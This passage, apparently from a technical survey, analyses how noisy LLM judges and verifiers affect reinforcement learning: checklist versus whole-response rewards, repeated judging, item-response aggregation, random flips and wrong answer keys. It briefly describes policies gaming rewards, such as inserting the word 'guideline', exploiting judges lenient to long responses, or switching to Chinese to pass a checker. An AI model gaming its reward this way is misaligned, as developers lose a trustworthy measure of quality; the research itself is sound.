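The last two rows are the most informative because the same model gave both sets of scores. Without a checklist, its feedback lowered all three results. The checklist apparently helped by directing the judge to each prompt's requirements, which a test of general preferences hardly measures. The added programs may account for part of the gain on IFEval, which also uses programs for grading.

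The ranking also depends on the test. On AlpacaEval, which measures general preference, the policy trained with Skywork beat the checklist policy by a large margin. Accuracy on a fixed set is therefore most useful when the test resembles both the training prompts and the behaviour developers want.

The checklist experiment used direct preference optimization instead of GRPO, so it trained on a fixed set of better and worse responses. The judge scored only responses that the starting model had written, so the policy could not find new responses that the judge would overrate.

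## Combining noisy verdicts into one reward

The harm from a verifier's mistakes depends partly on what it judges and how its verdicts become a reward. Developers can ask for a single verdict on the whole response, or ask for one per criterion and average them. Averaging cancels some random error, but it also gives credit to responses that fail.

### Strict success and partial credit

Suppose a prompt has $K$ criteria, and let $v_k^*$ be 1 if a response meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not. Dash and colleagues distinguish between strict success $S^*$, which is 1 only if the response meets every criterion, and partial credit $P^*$, the share of criteria that it meets:

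$$S^*=\prod_{k=1}^{K}v_k^*,\qquad P^*=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k^*,\qquad \Delta=P^*-S^*$$

They call the difference $\Delta$ the relaxation gap. It is zero for a response that meets all or none of the criteria. A response to the Paris prompt whose only fault is the word "travel" has a gap of 2/3. Longer checklists widen the gap for near misses, so a response that fails one criterion out of ten has a gap of 0.9.

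The choice between the two targets affects training even when every verdict is correct. In the first example with the Paris prompt, partial credit gave the four responses advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Under strict success, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.73 for the first response and −0.58 for each of the others. The two near misses now get the same advantage as the response that broke both rules. If the first response had also failed, every reward would have been zero under strict success and the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt.

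Strict success is therefore a poor guide for a policy that rarely succeeds. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that when all criteria must hold and the policy meets them independently, the benefit of improving on one is proportional to the probability of meeting all the others. Suppose there are three criteria and training raises the chance of meeting one of them by 10 percentage points. If the policy meets each of the other two 30% of the time, the chance of strict success rises by only 0.9 points. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the chance rises by 8.1 points. Expected partial credit rises by 3.3 points in both cases, so it rewards the improvement more than strict success does early on, and less once the policy nearly succeeds.

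A reward can also fall between the two targets. When Dash and colleagues use the policy as its own verifier, they give a full success a reward of 1 and multiply every lower score by a constant. With a constant of 0.5, for example, a response that meets two of three criteria would get 1/3 instead of 2/3.

### How averaging reduces the noise

A verdict on the whole response gives little information about any one requirement. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) quantifies this for a judge that compares two responses. If the judge weighs $K$ criteria equally, a difference on one criterion shifts the overall comparison by only $1/K$ of that difference. The overall comparison then carries on the order of $1/K^2$ as much information about that criterion as a direct comparison on it would. With five criteria, that is about a twenty-fifth.

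Separate verdicts avoid this dilution, and averaging them also reduces their random error. If the verifier says yes to criterion $k$ with probability $\mu_k$, the variance of that verdict is $\mu_k(1-\mu_k)$, which is largest at $\mu_k=1/2$, where it equals 1/4. If the errors on different criteria are independent, the variance of the average verdict $\bar v$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar v)=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k(1-\mu_k)\;\le\;\frac{1}{K^2}\cdot K\cdot\frac14=\frac{1}{4K}$$

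With the error rates given earlier for GPT-OSS-20B, a single verdict on a failing response has a variance of 0.224. If a response meets two of three criteria, the average of the three verdicts has a variance of 0.047, well below the bound of 0.083.

Independence is a strong assumption. By the formula for correlated votes given earlier, averaging ten verdicts of equal variance leaves 10% of that variance if their errors are independent, but 46% if the errors have a correlation of 0.4. Splitting one requirement into several similar criteria is unlikely to help much, because a verifier that misreads one of them will probably misread the rest.

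The calculation also assumes that errors are random, not systematic. If a verifier always overlooks the word "travel", its verdict has no variance, and averaging that verdict with others only reduces its weight in the score.

### When the average gives a better update

Averaging lowers the variance but replaces strict success with partial credit. Dash and colleagues compare these effects by treating strict success as the ideal reward and measuring how far each noisy reward moves the policy update from the ideal one. The update for a response is the difference between its reward and a baseline, multiplied by the direction of parameter change that makes the response more likely. The baseline and direction are the same for every reward, so comparing the rewards' average squared errors is enough.

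Let $f$ and $h$ be the false positive and false negative rates of the verdict on the whole response, and let $f'$, $h'$ and $J'$ be the false positive rate, false negative rate and $J$ for single criteria. If the errors on different criteria are independent, the checklist's squared error is no larger than that of the single verdict in either of these cases:

$$S^*=1\quad\text{and}\quad h'\le h$$

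$$S^*=0\quad\text{and}\quad (f'+J'\Delta)^2+\frac{1}{4K}\;\le\; f$$

On a successful response, the checklist is at least as good as the single verdict if the verifier wrongly rejects single criteria no more often than it wrongly rejects whole responses. On a failing response, the checklist's average reward must be low enough, after allowing for its variance, to do better than the single verdict.

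The second condition comes from comparing average squared errors on a failing response, whose ideal reward is 0. A single verdict equals 1 with probability $f$ and 0 otherwise, so its average squared error is $f$. The checklist's average reward is $f'+J'\Delta$, because the verifier accepts unmet criteria at rate $f'$ and met ones at rate $f'+J'$. Squaring this average and adding the variance bound gives the left side of the condition.

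To estimate the rates, Dash and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B judge responses from the untrained policy, both as a whole and one criterion at a time, and compared its verdicts with the rule-based checks. When judging whole responses, it accepted 47.7% of the successes and rejected 66.2% of the failures, for a $J$ of 0.14. On single criteria, $J$ was 0.59. The condition for successful responses therefore holds easily. With three criteria, the squared error falls from 0.523 to about 0.053.

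For failing responses, $f$ is 0.338, $f'$ is 0.283 and $J'$ is 0.590. With $K=3$, the result depends on how close the response came to succeeding.

| Criteria met by a failing response | Gap $\Delta$ | Average checklist reward | Left side of the condition | Right side ($f$) | Condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.283 | 0.163 | 0.338 | Yes |
| One of three | 1/3 | 0.480 | 0.313 | 0.338 | Yes |
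| Two of three | 2/3 | 0.676 | 0.541 | 0.338 | No |

The last row would fail even with the exact variance in place of the loose bound, because the left side would still be about 0.505. Adding criteria would not help, because the squared average alone is 0.457. By this measure, once a failing response meets more than about half of its criteria, the checklist is worse than the single verdict, no matter how many criteria the checklist has.

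Dash and colleagues also checked a stricter condition, which ignores variance and requires only that the checklist's average reward be at least as close to the ideal as the single verdict's. It held for 81.5% of the responses with GPT-OSS-20B and the same share with GPT-OSS-120B. A failing response satisfies this condition only if $J'\Delta\le f-f'$, which means it meets less than about 9% of the criteria with the smaller verifier and less than 1% with the larger one. On a short checklist, it would have to meet none. The 81.5% are therefore probably complete successes and complete failures, and the other 18.5% are probably partly successful responses, which are the ones a checklist scores differently from a strict pass or fail.

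### What remains after subtracting the group mean

The theorem penalizes checklists more than GRPO does because it counts the constant false positive rate $f'$ as an error. With these false positives, even a response that meets none of the checklist items has an average reward of 0.283 instead of 0. GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group mean, so training depends on whether a better response tends to outscore a worse one from the same group.

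The same estimates can answer that question. The table compares the whole-response verdict with the average of three verdicts and with a strict rule that gives a reward of 1 only if all three are yes, for one response that meets all three criteria and another that meets two. The calculation assumes that the verifier's errors are independent and that its rates for whole responses also apply to near misses.

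| Outcome | One verdict on the whole response | Average of three verdicts | All three verdicts must be yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success scores higher | 31.6% | 57.3% | 52.2% |
| Tie | 50.7% | 32.7% | 40.6% |
| Near miss scores higher | 17.7% | 9.9% | 7.2% |

So the average separates a success from a near miss better than the single verdict, even in the case where the single verdict is preferable according to the theorem. The real advantage may be larger, because near misses are probably harder to reject than typical failures.

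The last column suggests that most of the benefit comes from asking separate questions rather than from averaging the answers. A developer who wants strict success could judge each criterion separately and still require all of them to pass. This works less well for long checklists because false rejections accumulate. At a false negative rate of 12.7%, a response that meets all ten criteria would get ten yes verdicts only about 26% of the time.

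Subtracting the group mean doesn't entirely remove the effects of partial credit. A checklist still gives a higher reward to a failing response that meets two criteria than to one that meets only one, whereas strict success gives both the same reward. The difference is useful if the first response is a step towards success, but harmful if the policy can keep meeting easy criteria while missing the important one, as the medical policies in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did.

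### Checklists and whole-response verdicts in training

Dash and colleagues also trained policies on both kinds of reward. The starting policy scored 73.89 on IFEval, and a policy trained on the rule-based oracle scored 88.92.

| Verifier | Reward | IFEval | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | One verdict on the whole response | 80.80 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Average over a generated checklist | 84.20 | 69% |
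| GPT-OSS-120B | One verdict on the whole response | 85.58 | 78% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Average over a generated checklist | 85.00 | 74% |

The checklist was 3.4 points better with the smaller verifier and 0.58 points worse with the larger one. This fits the prediction that splitting the judgement helps most when whole-response verdicts are noisy, but the evidence is thin. On IFEval's 541 prompts, 3.4 points would be about 18 prompts and 0.58 points about three. Dash and colleagues report the best run from a sweep of learning rates for each setting and do not report how much results vary between runs.

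The larger verifier trained a slightly better policy with whole-response verdicts than with single-criterion verdicts, which is surprising because its $J$ was 0.26 for whole responses and 0.57 for single criteria. Dash and colleagues suggest that the rules used to check the verdicts underestimate the whole-response $J$. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for two science fiction books and a fixed closing phrase. A response that lists *1984* and *Brave New World* passes the rules, but a verifier reading the whole response might reject it because these books are often classed as political fiction. The comparison with the rules counts this as a false negative, even though the verifier applied a requirement that the rules can't check. If such cases are common, the whole-response $J$ is too low, and so is the advantage that the theorem gives to checklists on successful responses.

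The checklist policy still scored higher in mathematics, which was not part of the training data. With the larger verifier, it scored 90.20 on MATH-500, compared with 88.00 for the other policy. On AIME 2024, a much smaller set of competition problems, the scores were 40.00 and 39.17. Dash and colleagues suggest that graded rewards carry more information than a single pass or fail, but they did not test this explanation separately.

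Their whole-response verifier received the prompt but no checklist. But in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the judge read the whole rubric before giving an overall score, and that score did better than a weighted sum. A judge that gives a single score can therefore still use explicit criteria, and it can let one serious failure outweigh several minor successes.

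### Judging the same response several times

A verifier can also give different verdicts when it judges the same response against the same criterion more than once. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) collected three verdicts on each item in a sample from three medical and scientific datasets. Two verdicts on the same item agreed 94.9% of the time on average. But among pairs of responses with different rewards, only 70.6% kept their order when the verifier judged them again.

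Small disagreements have this large effect because most criteria do not affect the ranking. In Yazdani and colleagues' experiments, 52% to 81% of the criteria received the same verdict for every response in a group. Those shared verdicts have no effect in GRPO, so a few changed verdicts on the remaining criteria can reverse the order of two responses.

*RAR²* (2026) uses repeated verdicts to find the criteria whose differences are mostly noise. Let $q$ be the probability that the judge says yes to a particular response on a particular criterion. Across the responses in a group, the variance of one verdict $v$ splits into two parts:

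$$\operatorname{Var}(v)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(q)}_{\text{differences between responses}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}_{\text{disagreement on the same response}}$$

The intraclass correlation $\phi$ is the share of the total that comes from differences between responses. It also equals the correlation between two verdicts on the same response. Averaging $m$ verdicts leaves the differences between responses unchanged and divides the disagreement by $m$. The share of variance in the average verdict that reflects stable differences, called the reliability, is then

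$$\text{reliability}=\frac{m\phi}{1+(m-1)\phi}$$

*RAR²* requires good evidence that the reliability is at least 1/2, so that stable differences are at least as large as the remaining noise. By the reliability formula, this means the intraclass correlation $\phi$ must be at least $1/(m+1)$ for $m$ verdicts, or 1/6 for five.

This requirement is modest. Suppose the judge says yes 70% of the time to half of the responses and 30% of the time to the other half. The variance between responses is 0.04 and the disagreement is 0.21, so $\phi$ is 0.04/0.25, or 0.16, just below the threshold. Stable differences would account for only 16% of the observed variance with one verdict per response, and 49% with five. A developer who collects only one verdict per response can't estimate $\phi$, because they can't tell a real difference between two responses from a change in the judge's verdict.

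In training, the policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and gpt-oss-120b judged every response five times on every criterion. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the counts of yes verdicts and dropped a criterion for all 16 responses if the estimated probability that it was reliable enough was below 55%. They always kept criteria that had very large weights or too little data. The comparison policy also learned from the average of five verdicts but used all the criteria, so any difference comes from the filter, not the extra judging.

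The filter raised the average score over five test sets from 30.62 to 33.71 for a 4-billion-parameter policy and from 43.85 to 47.51 for a 30-billion-parameter one. The table gives the smaller policy's results on HealthBench and PRBench, a set of finance and law tasks with expert-written rubrics.

| Criteria used in the reward | HealthBench | PRBench, ordinary tasks | PRBench, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
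| All | 46.23 | 39.56 | 18.67 |
| Random ones removed | 43.09 | 38.85 | 12.26 |
| Filter at 40% | 46.71 | 40.12 | 18.85 |
| Filter at 55% | 49.71 | 43.01 | 20.76 |
| Filter at 70% | 44.62 | 39.54 | 18.49 |

Removing the same share of criteria at random made the policy worse, so the benefit depends on which criteria are removed. It also depends heavily on the threshold. With a 40% threshold, the filter removed only 1.6% of the criteria on HealthBench and had almost no effect. With a 70% threshold, it removed 25.8%, and the policy scored lower than the one trained on all the criteria. Scores stopped improving beyond five verdicts. Going from five to seven required 40% more calls to the judge and lowered the score in three of four comparisons.

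The model that judged the training responses also graded these tests, so its grades could favour whatever the training reward encouraged. A blind comparison by experts offers better evidence. On 100 HealthBench questions, the experts preferred the filtered policy's answer 72 times and the other policy's 9 times, with 19 ties. On 100 PRBench questions, they preferred the filtered policy's answer 79 times and the other policy's 18 times, with 3 ties.

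Another comparison with experts is harder to interpret. On PRBench, the decisions from the unfiltered reward matched the experts' labels on 72.2% of items, and those from *RAR²* matched on 95.9%. Wrong yes and no verdicts fell from 27.8% of all items to 1.8%. Filtering alone can't explain this drop, because a filter can only discard verdicts, not correct them, and it discarded only about 15% of the items. For at least a tenth of the items, either the judge's verdict or the experts' label must have differed between the two comparisons. The experts could label an item as irrelevant only when assessing *RAR²*, which may explain part of this difference.

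### Steady verdicts can still be wrong

An alternative to repeated judging is to make the judge deterministic with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. *RAR²* found that, compared with the judge's high-reasoning-effort setting, greedy decoding made verdicts more consistent but lowered their agreement with experts by more than 15% on both benchmarks.

Reliability therefore measures only whether a verdict will recur, and a recurring verdict can be wrong, as *RAR²* acknowledges. Suppose a judge marks the criterion "cites a clinical guideline" as met whenever a response contains the word "guideline". Responses with the word always get a yes and the others always get a no, so the intraclass correlation is 1, the highest possible value. The filter keeps the criterion, and the policy can earn the reward by adding that word. Repeated judging helps against random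 error but can give systematic error more influence, because the other criteria may be noisier than the one that is consistently misjudged.

Random error also varies greatly between judges. In *RAR²*, three models each graded the same 100 responses four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same total score all four times for 76% of the responses, Claude Opus 5 for 62% and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash for 40%. In a larger sample from Yazdani and colleagues, only 1.27% of verdicts differed from the majority of three. A developer with such a consistent judge has less to gain from repeating every verdict five times.

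### Inferring quality from the pattern of verdicts

Adding up verdicts across criteria discards information even when the verdicts aren't noisy. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes that counting satisfied criteria produces many ties, and that some methods avoid them by using the probability the judge assigns to "yes" instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Yazdani and colleagues found that, with a weighted sum of verdicts and groups of eight responses, 5.8% of pairs tied on a medical dataset and 20.6% on a scientific one.

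Their own method, Rubric Response Theory, treats a rubric like an exam. Item response theory, a branch of statistics used to design tests, assumes that each question has a difficulty and a discrimination, which describes how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. Here the criteria are the questions. If a response has quality $z$, it passes criterion $k$ with probability

$$P_k(z)=\Phi\big(a_k(z-b_k)\big)$$

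where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $b_k$ the difficulty and $a_k$ the discrimination. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, given a prior expectation that quality is near zero. A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and criterion, and training keeps updating it as the policy changes.

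Suppose three criteria each have a discrimination of 1, their difficulties are −1, 0 and 1, and the prior variance is 1. A response that fails only the hardest criterion gets a reward of about 0.34, and one that fails only the easiest gets about 0.25. An ordinary average gives both 2/3. The method ranks the second response lower because failing an easy criterion is stronger evidence of poor quality than failing a hard one.

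This reasoning requires all the criteria to measure a single underlying quality. It is better suited to a rubric on whether an explanation is correct than to one that asks for both brevity and full detail. The method also assumes that verdicts are independent once quality is known. In Yazdani and colleagues' tests, the fitted quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of criteria. Much of the rest came from criteria with similar wording, which the method partly counts twice.

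When used to train Qwen3.5-4B, the method scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO on the average share of criteria met. The difference was −0.2 points for Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, and each condition had only one training run, so the evidence that the method produces better policies is weak. The effect on length was more consistent, with shorter responses than under ordinary GRPO for all three policies on all four datasets. With Qwen3.5-2B, typical response length rose by 134% under the ordinary reward but by only 22% under the new one.

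The method can also choose which criteria to judge by estimating which verdicts would be most informative about the current responses. Judging half of the criteria this way gave an average score within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric. Judging fewer criteria matters when verification is the slowest stage of each training step.

### The best rule depends on where the errors fall

Yazdani and colleagues tested how their method handles errors by deliberately changing some real verdicts. They computed advantages from the same corrupted verdicts using both their method and the plain share of criteria met, so only the rule differed. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses the same control when it compares aggregation rules in training.

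The score is the cosine similarity between the advantages from the corrupted verdicts and those from the clean ones, where 100% means the update still points in the original direction. Each of the eight kinds of corruption changed the same expected number of verdicts. The last two columns count the combinations of dataset, policy and group size with a clear difference.

| Errors added (corruption level 0.20) | Advantage of Rubric Response Theory, in points | Clearly better | Clearly worse |
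|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped verdicts on all criteria | −0.8 | 0 | 17 |
| Lenient verdicts on all criteria | +0.7 | 15 | 0 |
| Lenient verdicts for longer responses | −1.2 | 0 | 19 |
| Mixture of flipped and lenient verdicts | +0.1 | 5 | 1 |
| Flipped verdicts on 30% of criteria | +5.1 | 19 | 0 |
| Errors on the least discriminating criteria | +2.0 | 8 | 0 |
| Errors on criteria with hedged wording | +1.4 | 8 | 0 |
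| Errors on the longest criteria | +1.3 | 8 | 0 |

When errors are concentrated on certain criteria, the verdicts on those criteria stop agreeing with the rest, so the method gives them less influence. The plain average does slightly better when flipped verdicts are spread over all criteria, because there is no particular criterion to discount.

The reference favours the plain average, because the clean advantages are also computed from the share of criteria met. Without any corruption, the plain average scores 100% by construction, while Rubric Response Theory scores between 95.6% and 98.9% on the three medical and scientific datasets. The gains of Rubric Response Theory under concentrated errors are therefore more impressive than they look. However, this test estimated difficulty and discrimination separately for each rubric from the corrupted verdicts, whereas the training runs used a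 network that takes the criteria as input. The test also did not train any policies.

Neither rule recovers the clean update. With errors on 30% of the medical criteria, the similarity to the clean update was 49.7% for the plain average and 55.7% for Rubric Response Theory. POW3R and DIVA did worse than the plain average, at 44.1% and 38.8%. Both give more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary between responses. This variation can come from random errors as well as from differences in quality, so these methods can amplify the noisiest criteria. *RAR²* needs repeated verdicts to distinguish the two sources of variation.

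When a judge is lenient towards longer responses, several verdicts on the same response rise together. Rubric Response Theory counts agreement among verdicts as evidence of quality, so it gives the longer response a higher reward than it deserves. A plain average also inflates the reward, but slightly less. An aggregation rule that uses only the verdicts can't distinguish a response that meets more criteria from one whose length makes the judge more generous.

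## Training under verifier errors the policy cannot exploit

No rule for combining verdicts removes every error, so the policy always learns partly from wrong verdicts. Random errors mainly weaken the learning signal, because the policy can't learn to trigger them.

### Why the signal shrinks by J

Suppose each response gets a single verdict as its reward. Let $r_i^*$ be 1 if response $i$ is correct and 0 if it is not, with $f$ and $h$ again the false positive and false negative rates. If the errors are random, the response's average reward is $f+Jr_i^*$, as shown earlier. Subtracting the group mean gives

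$$\mathbb{E}[r_i-\bar r]=(f+Jr_i^*)-(f+J\bar r^*)=J\,(r_i^*-\bar r^*)$$

The constant $f$ cancels, and every centred reward shrinks by the same factor. As long as $J$ is positive, the average update keeps its direction.

Suppose a group has eight responses, two of them correct, and the verifier has a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, so $J$ is 0.7.

| | Correct response | Wrong response | Group mean |
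|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| True reward minus the mean | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Average noisy reward | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Average noisy reward minus the mean | 0.525 | −0.175 | 0 |

These figures are averages over many groups. The verifier judges all eight responses correctly in only about 34% of groups ($0.8^2\times0.9^6$), and in the rest at least one response gets credit or blame it doesn't deserve. Random errors therefore make updates more erratic as well as smaller.

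GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change too. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that the errors then multiply the signal by $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, where $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the true and noisy rewards over all the policy's possible responses. In the example, $\sigma$ is 0.433 and $\tilde\sigma$ is 0.447, so the factor is 0.68 instead of 0.70. The factor falls further below $J$ for prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time, the same verifier cuts the signal to 45% of its original strength, because false positives create most of the variation in the rewards. In Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, the factor is exactly $J$.

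### Positive, zero and negative J

Researchers test such predictions by flipping a trusted checker's verdicts with a known probability, training a policy on the noisy verdicts, and evaluating the policy with the original checker. Because they choose the flip probability, they know the error rates exactly.

Rad and colleagues first derived what should happen over a whole run. If $p$ is the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a simplified model of GRPO with one kind of correct response and one kind of wrong response gives

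$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Only $J$ can change the sign of the right-hand side. If $J$ is positive, $p$ falls towards zero however noisy the verifier is, so errors slow training but do not reduce final accuracy. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", and estimate that training with a verifier whose $J$ is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. If $J$ is zero, the policy drifts, and if $J$ is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. The policy also has to answer correctly some of the time, because under the equation $p$ does not change at $p=1$.

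They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, with groups of eight, no KL penalty and five runs per setting. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved | Change from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
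| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The sign of $J$ predicted whether the policy improved or got worse. Even a slightly negative $J$ made the policy collapse, although Rad and colleagues suggest that failing policies may also have written overlong responses, which automatically scored zero. Wu and colleagues saw a similarly rapid collapse when they inverted the rewards for newly generated arithmetic problems.

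The experiment gives stronger evidence that verifier noise slows learning than that it leaves the final accuracy unchanged. With a $J$ of 0.7, the policy recovered 73% of the headroom, and accuracy was still rising in all the runs with positive $J$ when training stopped. The noisy runs might have caught up with longer training, but the experiment was too short to show this.

False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. Rad and colleagues say this agrees with their theory, but the theory predicts that, late in training, mistakes disappear faster when there are no false negatives, which favours the run with only false positives, the one that did worse. The start of training offers a better explanation. For a prompt that the policy solves 13% of the time, the verifier with only false positives accepts 74% of responses, and fewer than a fifth of those are correct.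 The verifier with only false negatives accepts 4%, all of them correct. In groups of eight responses, the average gap in advantage between a correct and a wrong response works out at about 0.60 with only false positives and 0.75 with only false negatives. The order reverses once the policy is right 87% of the time, so false positives are probably more harmful mainly on prompts that the policy usually fails.

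### Errors that hit a whole group

$J$ does not measure how errors are distributed among the responses being compared. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained policies on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, using the share of tests passed as the reward and groups of 16. They flipped test results with 10% probability in four ways, each with a $J$ of 0.8. The table shows the highest average reward on 90 validation problems, multiplied by 100.

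| What each random flip changes | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| Every result in the group | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One test, for every response in the group | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| Every test, for one response | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| One test, for one response | 85.4 | 87.5 |

Performance fell by at most 1.4 points when flips affected the whole group, and by 3.0 to 4.6 points when they affected single responses. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, but the pattern is the same for both models.

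Flipping every result in a group exactly reverses its advantages. If this happens with probability $q$, the average advantage is $(1-2q)$ times the true one. At a 10% flip rate, 90% of groups are entirely correct, compared with only 19% of groups of 16 when each response is flipped independently. Groups in which every response passes probably add to the difference between these two kinds of noise. Flipping all the results in such a group leaves the rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from it. Flipping just one result in such a group of 16 gives that correct response an advantage of about −3.9.

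Plesner and colleagues then varied the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3-8B. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the loss stayed below 1 point up to a rate of 20% and was 2.0 points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these losses. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The peak score fell to 81.7 at 40% and 59.9 at 50%. The score at 50% is still well above the untrained model's 48.7, even though $J$ is zero, because the experiment never flipped the penalty for omitting a code block. Some of the improvement at every noise level therefore comes from learning the format.

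Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but this can't show which error is worse. When flips affect the whole group, swapping the rates leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from small effects of the format penalty. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper for the advice to put precision first, but its current version doesn't contain it.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, also flipped all the rewards for a question together, because they expected that flipping rewards for single responses would only slow learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems using proximal policy optimization with no KL penalty. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to 75.9% with clean rewards, and to 72.0% with rewards flipped for 40% of the questions. Training failed when rewards were flipped for 50% of the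 questions.

Most of that improvement evidently needed no information about correctness, although it looks like 95% of the headroom from a verifier with a $J$ of 0.2. Lv and colleagues also trained a policy only to use phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking its answers, and it peaked at 70.2%. Correct verdicts added 5.6 points to that peak, and verdicts flipped 40% of the time added 1.8, about a third as much.

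The effect of verifier errors also depends on the policy. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study at 30% flips, where a $J$ of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly finds that tolerance of noisy rewards depends on how well a model already suits the task. Llama models are not always less tolerant than Qwen models, however. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments with a $J$ of 0.3, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B lost 27.4.

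### When slower learning becomes a permanent loss

"Rate, not fate" assumes unlimited training and no constraint keeping the policy near its starting point. With a fixed number of steps, slower learning produces a worse final policy. A KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, can make the loss in performance permanent because the errors weaken the reward but not the penalty it is balanced against.

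El Mansouri and colleagues calculate where this balance lies. If the reference model solves a prompt with probability $s_0$ and the penalty has strength $\beta$, the trained policy settles at a success rate $s$ that satisfies

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s}=\log\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}+\frac{J}{\beta\,\tilde\sigma(s)}$$

With $s_0=0.25$ and $\beta=1$, the policy settles at 81% with a perfect verifier and at 57% with the verifier from the eight-response example. More training can't close this gap. A weaker penalty narrows it. With $\beta=0.5$, the policy settles at nearly 100% and 88%, respectively. Rad and colleagues reach the same qualitative conclusion when they add a KL penalty to their equation.

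These effects may explain why El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of up to 30.7 points from random flips, much larger than those Plesner and Lv found. Their runs had a fixed number of epochs and a KL penalty, but lacked GRPO's usual clipping rule. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised the score of the policy trained on noisy rewards by about 6 points, so the unusual setup probably accounts for part of the loss.

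### Wrong labels that match the policy's own mistakes

A wrong answer in the key stays wrong throughout training, unlike random flips, which vary from one encounter with a prompt to the next. This counts here as a criterion error, because the checker correctly applies a false requirement. As with random flips, the policy can't exploit the error in general, since no word or format earns the reward on other prompts.

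*Spurious Rewards* reported that training on wrong answers was nearly as good as training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, inspected 20 of the answers labelled wrong and found that eight were correct. They had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to each problem, then removed the 16.4% of examples whose labels were correct. This left 12,769 problems, each labelled with a wrong answer that Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself had generated.

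The same model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on these labels than when trained on correct ones. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Averaged over several maths tests, the drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. With multiple attempts per problem, the policy trained entirely on wrong labels also solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

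The model learned these labels easily because it already tended to give those answers. Its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct labels, and its responses became less varied. Random labels were worse still and left the policy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model.

Averaging $J$ across prompts hides this kind of error. On a prompt with a wrong label, the checker rejects every correct response, so the false negative rate is 1 and $J$ equals minus the false positive rate. If 30% of the wrong responses match the wrong label, $J$ is −0.3 on that prompt. If half of the prompts have such labels and the rest are clean, the average is still positive, at 0.35, even though half of the prompts push the policy towards a specific mistake every time they appear.

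Human errors can have similar effects. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the corrected set scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than when trained on the original.

The papers that call noise harmless and the one that calls it destructive therefore studied different errors and measured noise differently. Flipping 50% of verdicts removes all information about correctness. When 50% of the labels are wrong, the other half of the prompts are still checked against correct labels, and even with a wrong label the checker rightly rejects most wrong answers. Zhu and Kang's policy lost only a little over 3 points on MATH-500 in that case. At 10% noise, wrong labels lowered the score by 1.5 points and whole-group flips lowered Qwen3-8B's by about 1, so the results are closer than the papers'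 titles suggest.

Systematic false negatives do moderate harm too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which correcting a rule-based checker's false negatives raised the average score from 51.8 to 54.5. In another, the checker rejected correct answers written in English, and the policy learned to answer in Chinese.

### Correcting the update

If developers know the error rates, they can try to undo the shrinkage. The backward correction replaces each noisy reward $\tilde r$ with

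$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-f}{J}$$

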